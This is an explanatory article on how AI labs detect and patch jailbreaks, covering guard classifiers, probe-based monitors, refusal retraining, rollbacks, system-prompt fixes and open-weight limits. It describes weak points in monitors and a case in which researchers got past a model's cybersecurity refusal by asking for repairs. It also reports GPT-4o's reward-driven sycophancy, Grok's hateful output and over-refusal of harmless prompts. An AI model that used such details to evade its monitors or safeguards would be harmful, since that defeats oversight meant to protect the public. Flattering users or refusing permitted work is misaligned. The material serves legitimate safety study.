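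| Prompting the guard with examples | The guard model sees the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt before it decides | Held up better on altered attacks than pattern matching or embeddings |
| Fine-tuning the guard | The developer retrains the guard model on the attacks, variants and harmless prompts | Best on familiar and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Defensive text | The system adds a reminder to the user's prompt before the main model reads it | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

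With one example of each strategy, fine-tuning the guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones. For example, if an attack worked 24% of the time before the patch, a 240-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.1%, and a 15-fold reduction to 1.6%.

The second reduction is smaller because the guard trains on generated variants that copy the structure of the observed attack and mostly change the harmful request inside it. These variants include many examples close to the original attack but few of the ways an attacker might rework it. The retrained guard therefore relies partly on features specific to the original, which an altered attack may not have. This problem is clearest in pattern matching, since a pattern describes particular wording.

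Most of the improvement came from the variants. The fine-tuned guard let through 12% of familiar and altered attacks combined when trained without variants, and about 1.3% when trained with the full set. For the run without variants, the researchers repeated the observed examples until the training set was the same size, so the improvement came from variety and not just from more training. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently. The attack success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, with some rises and falls in between.

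Some of the variants were flawed. In one case, the researchers wanted an attack that asked for bomb-making instructions, but the model produced a request for help building an emergency warning device from household items. A guard trained on this as an example of an attack learns to block a harmless request. A lab can reduce the problem by checking each variant before using it, though this slows the patch.

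A stricter guard catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, so Peng and colleagues reset the blocking threshold after fine-tuning to keep refusals at their previous rate. But they set the threshold on the training data, and the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that the guard probably did well on harmless prompts partly because it had adapted to WildChat. A lab's own users could see more false positives than this test suggests.

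Rapid response works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers to cause harm, because the lab has time to notice and patch first. If a single answer could cause a disaster, patching afterwards is too late. The researchers warn that attackers who know how the response works might design attacks around it, and that a guard built from a language model can itself be jailbroken. They had to adapt one of their six attacks to fool the guard as well as the main model.

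In its ASL-3 safeguards report, Anthropic assessed the effectiveness of rapid response and of its classifiers separately. During its 2025 public demo, the company left the classifiers unchanged so that participants had a fixed target. Anthropic said that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a vulnerability.

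### Constitutional Classifiers

Unlike rapid response, which needs an attack to start from, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written description of what the model should and shouldn't discuss, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the harmful list in *Constitutional Classifiers* covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes explaining common medicines, high-school chemistry and how manufacturers make soap.

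Anthropic turns these rules into training data with a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude that was not trained to refuse. This model writes requests for every category on both lists, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains the classifiers on all of it.

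This gives Anthropic two ways to update the classifier without collecting data by hand. If the classifier missed a dangerous subject, Anthropic can add the subject to the constitution and generate examples of it. If it missed a new style of attack, Anthropic can rewrite its existing synthetic requests in that style, which turns one reported attack into training examples on every subject in the constitution. The second method is similar to the proliferation step in rapid response, and Peng worked on both projects.

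Adding data generated from the harmless list also improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, because a lab can block only as much as its limit on false positives allows. If a classifier confuses chemistry homework with weapons work, the lab has to raise the blocking threshold until the homework gets through, which also lets some attacks through. A classifier that separates the two more accurately can use a lower threshold. In early experiments, Anthropic also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version of the classifier wrongly refused, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

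Poor training data can make a classifier worse. Anthropic's researchers recommend checking that a generated attack actually gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. When training their improved classifiers, they also left out data from automated red-teaming, because many of its supposedly harmless requests were too close to the harmful categories and blurred the boundary between the two. Classifiers built from a model with only its initial training on text did better than those built from a finished assistant, probably because the assistant had already learned a different standard for what counts as harmful.

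The original system had two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other scored the model's answer after each token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the answer if the score crossed a threshold. To choose a threshold for each classifier, Anthropic tried many combinations and picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the false positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point.

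A classifier that scores an answer as it appears might stop it too late. Anthropic tested this by cutting off blocked answers where the output classifier would have stopped them, then checking whether the text the user would already have seen was harmful. It was in about 1.2% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

### The two-stage design

New training examples sometimes aren't enough to block an attack. When Anthropic tested its original system further, attackers found ways to make a request or an answer look harmless to a classifier that checked only that half of the conversation. An output classifier can't reliably catch an answer whose meaning depends on a request it isn't given, however many examples it trains on. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. Its existing input classifier could do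 this without special training.

The exchange classifier let through fewer serious attacks but cost about 50% more to run. Anthropic reduced the cost by adding a cheaper classifier that checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a case to a manager. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so many more false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

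In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. In its basic form, the probe estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights set in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then sums the results and a constant *b*. The function σ converts this raw score into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. Anthropic also averages the scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

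When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gave an exchange a suspicious score of 2 but the classifier gave it −3, the final score would be −0.25 and the answer would go through. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. On Anthropic's red-teaming data, the probe and an outside classifier agreed less with each other than two outside classifiers did.

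*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs. In this comparison, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
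| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage, with a small classifier first | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage, with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

The savings are large and credible. The differences in robustness are less certain, because a second finding would have doubled the last rate. Anthropic also changed the reward structure and half of the questions before testing the two-stage systems, and the designs protected different Claude models.

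The two-stage design complicates patching because the lab has to find out which stage failed. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger second-stage classifier, which never checked the rest. If an attack gets past the probe, retraining the stronger classifier won't stop it. After any repair, the lab has to test the stages both separately and together.

A probe is quick to train. Anthropic got no benefit from using more than about a quarter of its training data, and its engineers can train several versions at once. But a probe reads one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. Anthropic also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers it was compared with, which is one reason not to rely on it alone to block answers.

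### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also passes suspicious content from classifiers that need little compute to ones that need more. With GPT-5.6, it introduced the activation classifiers that can pause an answer. These read the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's probe does. In the separate system that scans all conversations, topical classifiers run first and the safety reasoner runs second.

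OpenAI's first stage uses topical classifiers, which detect the subject of a conversation, while Anthropic trains its first stage to detect harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts. This difference probably affects which new attacks each company has to patch for. A topical classifier should usually still flag an unfamiliar style of attack if the conversation is recognizably about biology. If the attack disguises the subject, the classifier may miss it, and the safety reasoner won't review it. OpenAI reduces this risk by running two kinds of topical classifier on its larger models, one that reads text and one that reads activations, and sending the conversation to the safety reasoner if either flags it.

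| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 test set | Share of high-risk cases the monitors caught |
|---|---|
| Biology, overall | 94.8% |
| Biology, from the prompt | 87.7% |
| Biology, from the answer | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity, overall | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity, from the prompt | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity, from the answer | 79.8% |

OpenAI built this test from difficult and borderline cases, so the monitors probably catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone because the system has two chances to catch each case.

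OpenAI says it responds to a reported jailbreak by reproducing it, mitigating it and testing again. Before the GPT-5.6 launch, four private red-teaming organizations attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as they reported findings. The testers could see the classifiers' decisions in real time and read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a case. Real attackers don't get this information, but it helps with repairs because it can show which part failed. If the topical classifier missed the subject, OpenAI needs to retrain it. If the reasoner saw the exchange and misjudged it, clearer policy wording might be enough.

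These repairs can be quite specific. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported, but the institute still expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each model, so a new model needs its own. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, has no activation classifiers, so a patch to the ones on other models would not change it.

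### Can a classifier keep itself up to date?

All of these repairs need a person or another system to notice the attack first. Piet and colleagues, mostly at UC Berkeley, studied whether a classifier could keep up with new jailbreaks by itself. They built and released a public dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated over ten months of 2023.

A classifier was trained on one month of labeled data and then not updated. At a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. It caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period.

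The researchers then tried self-training. Each week, the current classifier labeled all the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers treated these labels as correct, added the prompts to the training set, and trained the next week's classifier on all the data so far. Humans labeled only the first month's prompts. This version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, matching the result when humans labeled every prompt every week. Out of 1,000 jailbreaks, the static classifier would miss about 42 and the self-trained one about 3.

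Self-training worked here because jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of each week's attacks were similar enough to earlier ones for the existing classifier to label them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next small change. However, the slow change partly reflects how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for prompts that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favoring those that were popular or gaining votes, and paired them with different harmful requests, so the same attacks kept coming back. The dataset also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around the detector.

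The obvious danger is that a classifier will learn from its own mistakes. If it labels a new attack as harmless, the next version trains on that label and may become more confident that the attack is harmless. Piet and colleagues looked for conditions in which self-training would fail. These figures show the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate:

| Setup | No retraining | Self-training | Retraining with human labels |
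|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month of initial labels, retraining only on the half of the data the classifier was least sure about | 98.0% | 97.8% | Not tested |
| A model about a third of the size | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
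| Retraining only the final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In several setups, the self-trained classifier did slightly worse than a static one. These gaps may be noise, since the researchers ran most of the comparisons once and the static classifier's score varied by about two points when they repeated the main experiment. The gap between self-training and training on human labels is more convincing. Even the small model caught nearly everything when it was trained on correct labels, so the main problem was label quality.

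Self-training has a bigger weakness against entirely new attacks. The researchers tested their detector on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that weren't in the dataset, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. Suppose a detector with the 14% rate received 100 such attacks in a week. It would label 14 as jailbreaks and 86 as harmless, and retraining on these labels each week would reinforce the error.

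Piet and colleagues propose a second system, active monitoring, to find attacks like these. It looks for prompts that got a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, and tests whether the jailbreak also works with ten other harmful questions. Because the test depends on what the prompt does, not how it looks, it needs no earlier examples of the attack. It caught 51% of the successful attacks from one of the two new families and 79% from the other. On the main dataset it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, and the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

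Self-training therefore suits gradual changes in attacks, which it can follow with little effort. A new kind of attack calls for rapid response, because a person or a separate monitor has to label some examples correctly before retraining will help.

### A patch pipeline

The pseudocode below combines steps from these studies and from the labs' accounts of their own systems. It isn't any one company's procedure.

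```
PATCH(report, live_system):

    attack = reproduce(report, live_system)
    if the attack does not work:
        ask the finder for more detail and stop

    part = find which part of the system let the attack through

    if a software fault caused the failure:
        candidate = live_system with the fault corrected
    else:
        variants = write many similar attacks on other harmful subjects
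        variants = keep those that get harmful answers
                   from an unprotected model
        harmless = write harmless requests that resemble the attack
        set aside some variants and harmless requests for testing

        candidate = live_system with part retrained on
                    old training data + remaining variants
                    + remaining harmless requests
        set the strictest blocking threshold that stays
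        within the false positive limit

    compare candidate with live_system on:
        - the reported attack and the variants set aside
        - altered attacks by people who have not seen the variants
        - every old attack, scored separately by type
        - ordinary harmless requests
        - harmless requests in sensitive subjects
        - the complete system, on every app and cloud service

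    if candidate fails any comparison:
        add training examples, replace the used test cases,
        retrain and compare again

    run candidate on live traffic without letting it block anything
    if false positives stay within the limit:
        release candidate
        keep the old version ready to restore
        invite the finder to attack the new version
```

The lab checks for a software fault early because retraining can't fix one. In Anthropic's first large red-teaming program, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. The lab also needs to test the complete system everywhere it runs, since a good classifier doesn't help if one service connects it incorrectly.

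The pipeline replays old attacks by type because an average can hide a regression. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of each of ten equally common types of attack. After retraining, it catches 99% of nine types but only 75% of the tenth. Its average has risen to 96.6%, but it now misses 25% of the tenth type, up from 5%. Anthropic's researchers recommend regression tests to find this kind of weakness in a system that looks better overall.

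Labs also need to measure false positives separately for different kinds of harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 chemistry classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26% from a graduate-level one. Ordinary traffic contains few graduate-level chemistry questions, so a lab that measured only its overall false positive rate could easily miss the higher rate on those questions.

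People have to write some of the altered attacks because automated tests become less informative with use. If engineers keep adjusting a classifier until it passes the same synthetic tests, it may learn to handle only those tests and stay vulnerable to other attacks. Anthropic's researchers therefore recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company has let government testers attack prototypes of its safeguards before the safeguards went live.

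In a shadow deployment, the new classifier runs on live traffic but doesn't block anything. Anthropic ran its probe-based system this way for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month is a long time to leave a serious jailbreak open, so an urgent patch would need a shorter trial or temporary limits on access. Sometimes no threshold will both stop the attack and stay within the false positive limit. The lab then has to choose between blocking more harmless requests, restricting access to the model, and leaving the jailbreak open while it keeps working on the classifier.

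## When does a lab change the model itself, and when can it not?

A classifier can block the harmful answer that a jailbreak produces, but the model can still produce that answer if a later attack gets past the classifier. To make the model itself harder to misuse, a lab has to retrain it or edit its instructions. The lab can also bring back an older version, or restrict who uses the model while the weakness remains. These options depend on the lab running the model on its own servers, so a developer that has published the weights for download loses most of them.

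### Retraining refusals

To retrain refusals, a lab gives the model examples of an attack and the responses it should have given. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs a plain harmful request, which the model already refuses, with the same request rewritten as a jailbreak, for example as role-play or a hypothetical. Training moves the model's response to the jailbreak toward its response to the plain request. The researchers trained on 100 such requests and tested on 100 others.

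This saves people from writing the refusals by hand, but it only works if the model refuses the plain request. If the model answers a dangerous question when asked directly, the lab has to get the refusal some other way.

Training on refusals alone can also teach the model the wrong rule. If every role-play prompt in the training data is paired with a refusal, the model can fit the data perfectly by refusing all role-play. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls the harmless cues that a model learns to associate with refusing "refusal triggers." Adding general harmless text to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still refuse harmless questions that are close in meaning to the harmful examples. For instance, a model trained to refuse questions about making nerve agents might also refuse a question about treating nerve agent poisoning.

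The training data therefore needs harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. For *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers took harmless prompts that use the role-play, personas and hypothetical framing of jailbreaks. They had the model answer each prompt four times and used another model to identify refusals. If any of the four answers were not refusals, they trained the model on one of them.

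The larger of the two models refused these prompts 17.5% of the time. The method kept 91% of the prompts and discarded the other 9%, because the model refused all four times and so produced no answer to train on. The discarded prompts account for about half of all the refusals. They are also the harmless requests on which the model most needs correcting, so a lab using this method would need good answers to them from another model or from people.

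For GPT-5.6's biology training, OpenAI used real conversations, synthetic ones and mixtures of the two, based on scenarios covering many dangerous agents and laboratory workflows. It then added data for cases where earlier models had refused too little or too much, but only the over-refusals decreased.

### Why retraining is slow and has side effects

A filter only blocks content, so a lab can test a new version mostly by checking what it blocks. Retraining a model to change its refusals can also change its code, medical advice or jokes, because the same weights produce all of them.

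OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses, which are scored using several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

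In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is the rating from one signal and each *w* is its weight. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on user feedback rates the flattering answer 3 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A small change in the weights can reverse which behavior training encourages, without anyone intending it.

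OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. A lab that adds a stronger reward for refusing a new jailbreak runs a similar risk, because that reward can also weaken the effect of the others.

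Testing the combined model takes time. OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety, and released it to a small group of users to compare it with the existing version. Over roughly a year, it shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks, which would be a long wait for a fix to a serious jailbreak.

OpenAI now also looks for side effects by replaying old conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new final response to each, and used automated labels to count violations. From this simulation, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories at once, so either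 difference could be chance. Ordinary conversations contain few new jailbreaks, so the method is better for finding what a patch has broken than for testing whether it stops the attack.

### Rolling back an update

When a new version turns out badly, a lab can restore the previous one. OpenAI did this after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. This was a safety problem, though not a jailbreak, because the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

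OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early use for the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

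OpenAI admitted that none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and users in the small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no firm rule that let their doubts stop a launch. It gave more weight to the numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release.

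In addition to the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

Rolling back to an older model fixes a jailbreak only if the older model resists it. That could be true when an update reopens an old exploit. It is much less likely when someone discovers a new technique, since the older model may never have been trained against it either. A rollback also removes the update's improvements, including any other safety fixes.

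### Editing the system prompt

OpenAI's Sunday night edit shows why a lab might change the system prompt first. The lab can do it within hours, without changing the weights. But a few badly chosen lines in the prompt can do damage just as quickly, as xAI (now SpaceXAI) found with its chatbot Grok in July 2025.

Early that month, xAI publicly changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the results. According to xAI, the more serious failure came from a separate accident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that feeds the Grok bot on X added outdated instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

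xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It then experimented with the instructions to find which ones were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In a thread full of hate speech, following those last two instructions meant producing more hate speech.

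xAI deleted the instructions, rewrote the surrounding system, and tested it on simulated versions of the posts that had caused trouble. It said that it normally tests both the underlying model and the complete bot, including the prompt, before a release. It did not explain why those tests had missed the change. But it added monitoring and new pre-release procedures, which suggests that an update to the surrounding code could reach users without the testing a new model would get.

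A week later, xAI had to edit the prompt again, this time for its new model, Grok 4. *15th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the company's explanation. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme that the first failure had produced. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis". The new line may well have stopped the searches, but the tendency remained in the weights, and a differently worded question might still bring it out.

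xAI had also used a simpler repair that May. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company blamed an unauthorized prompt edit for Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and restored the previous text. Restoring a prompt is much easier than restoring a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The same ease helps an unauthorized or untested edit reach users.

Prompt edits are probably a weaker defense against jailbreaks than against accidents like these. Some jailbreaks get the model to disregard its instructions, and an attacker can try to override a new line the same way. A lab may therefore use the prompt as a temporary patch and train the behavior into a later model. OpenAI did this for a different problem, coding models that overwrote users' work. It gave earlier models extra cautionary instructions, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid the mistake without them. On a difficult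 test, Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, scoring 0.83 against 0.88, but the two tied at 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

### Restricting access while a weakness remains

A lab sometimes releases a model knowing it probably still has jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. If jailbreaks remain at release, the lab can try to stop an attacker before they have used the model long enough to do serious harm.

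OpenAI takes this approach because it thinks someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems at many steps, so frequent refusals or a ban would get in the way even if one answer slipped through. If each harmful exchange had an independent 5% chance of getting the account banned, and the attacker needed 60 exchanges, the probability of finishing without a ban would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. This estimate is optimistic for the lab, because a real attacker can open new accounts or divide the work among several people.

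OpenAI can also act on a pattern of requests that would each look harmless alone. Many security questions are legitimate, but repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against an account. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's API can attach a safety identifier to each person's traffic, which lets OpenAI restrict one abusive user without cutting off everyone else who uses the app. The identifier is optional, so this only works where developers use it.

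OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", since people defending a network often ask the same questions as people attacking one. This is partly why it offers verified access. Individuals can prove their identity to join its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and organizations can apply for their teams. Its biology program is for organizations, and OpenAI reviews how they intend to use the model. OpenAI still monitors members of both programs and blocks the most dangerous requests. If a new jailbreak forces it to restrict the public model, it can leave more of the model's abilities available to verified users.

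A verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires individual members of the cyber program to turn on stronger account security and returns them to default access if they don't.

### When people already have the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because it controlled every copy. It does not control the copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, fewer people would get it, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could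 share them.

The other repairs fail for similar reasons. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch it off and write their own system prompt. They also don't need an account that the developer could ban. License terms offer little help against someone working in private. TechInformed reports that the license for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sets conditions for some businesses that sell access to it, but those conditions don't apply to internal use.

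Refusal training remains in a model's weights after release, but people can remove it with more training. An attacker who has the weights may therefore not need a jailbreak. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can realistically do is make removing them take a lot of resources.

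Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, worries that future safety improvements won't reach models already released. This concern applies much more strongly to open-weight models, because a company that hosts an old model can put a new classifier in front of it or retire it, but nobody can do that to every downloaded copy.

Developers of open-weight models have to do most of their safety work before release. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can still get the model to reveal it.

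Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. UK and US government testers had found that the earlier K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work, according to TechInformed. For the new model, Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in the mid-training data, which is used between initial and final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed both and kept general coding tasks.

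Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the security data. The test covered recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results alongside those of two other open models:

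| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data left in | 90.5% |

Removing the data lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, which undid only about a sixth of its gain of about 57 points over K3. The model could still exploit 81% of these flaws, so it remained very capable.

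Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower goal than making the model harmless (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). On Moonshot's own test, the cut in hacking ability moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. Moonshot also said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cut worked by that standard, but the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

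The effect may have been modest partly because of when Moonshot removed the data. Models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Maier thinks K3.1 Pro was built on the same base as K3. If so, it could have kept whatever security knowledge K3 had learned.

Cybersecurity is also hard to filter. Some studies have greatly reduced what models know about biological threats by filtering their pretraining data, though another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. But hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and with defending software, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them. A developer may also not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Since security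 material is widely available, someone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in.

Labs still have good reasons to publish the weights. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. But according to The Decoder, the UK institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Both claims can be true, so testing before release is especially important.

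Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged releases, in which a developer first offers limited access while it can still change its safeguards or plans. Moonshot's schedule for K3.1 Pro allowed a short staged release. The company made the model available through its own apps and API on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4, so it had at most twelve days to find and fix problems while it still controlled every copy. OpenAI's outside testers had more than a month with GPT-5.6, a model that OpenAI could keep patching after release.

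## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was bypassed?

Because Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 on its own servers, it could switch the model off for every user, which no developer of an open-weight model can do. It did so on June 12, 2026, and brought the model back on July 1 with a new classifier. This is the best-documented jailbreak patch so far, but much of the record comes from Anthropic or from unnamed insiders on both sides, who contradict each other on some of the most important points.

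### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so its safeguards mattered a great deal. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. It had also notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

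That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, stress-tested Fable 5 and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy also told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised it on a call scheduled for another purpose. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a government request for feedback.

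Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Public accounts of the jailbreak describe only Amazon's findings, so it's hard to know whether the other companies found anything different.

On Friday, senior officials met to decide on a response, then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed every safeguard, but did not persuade them. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

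US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because it had no way to tell which users the order covered. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, published the log of a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The calls stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Some developers' automated work stopped partway through a task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

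### What the Amazon report showed

The fullest outside account of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Moussouris a copy and asked for an opinion. Moussouris has said that Anthropic isn't paying for the work and that apparently no other outside expert has read the report.

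Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but the researchers got it to repair the flaws. They then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

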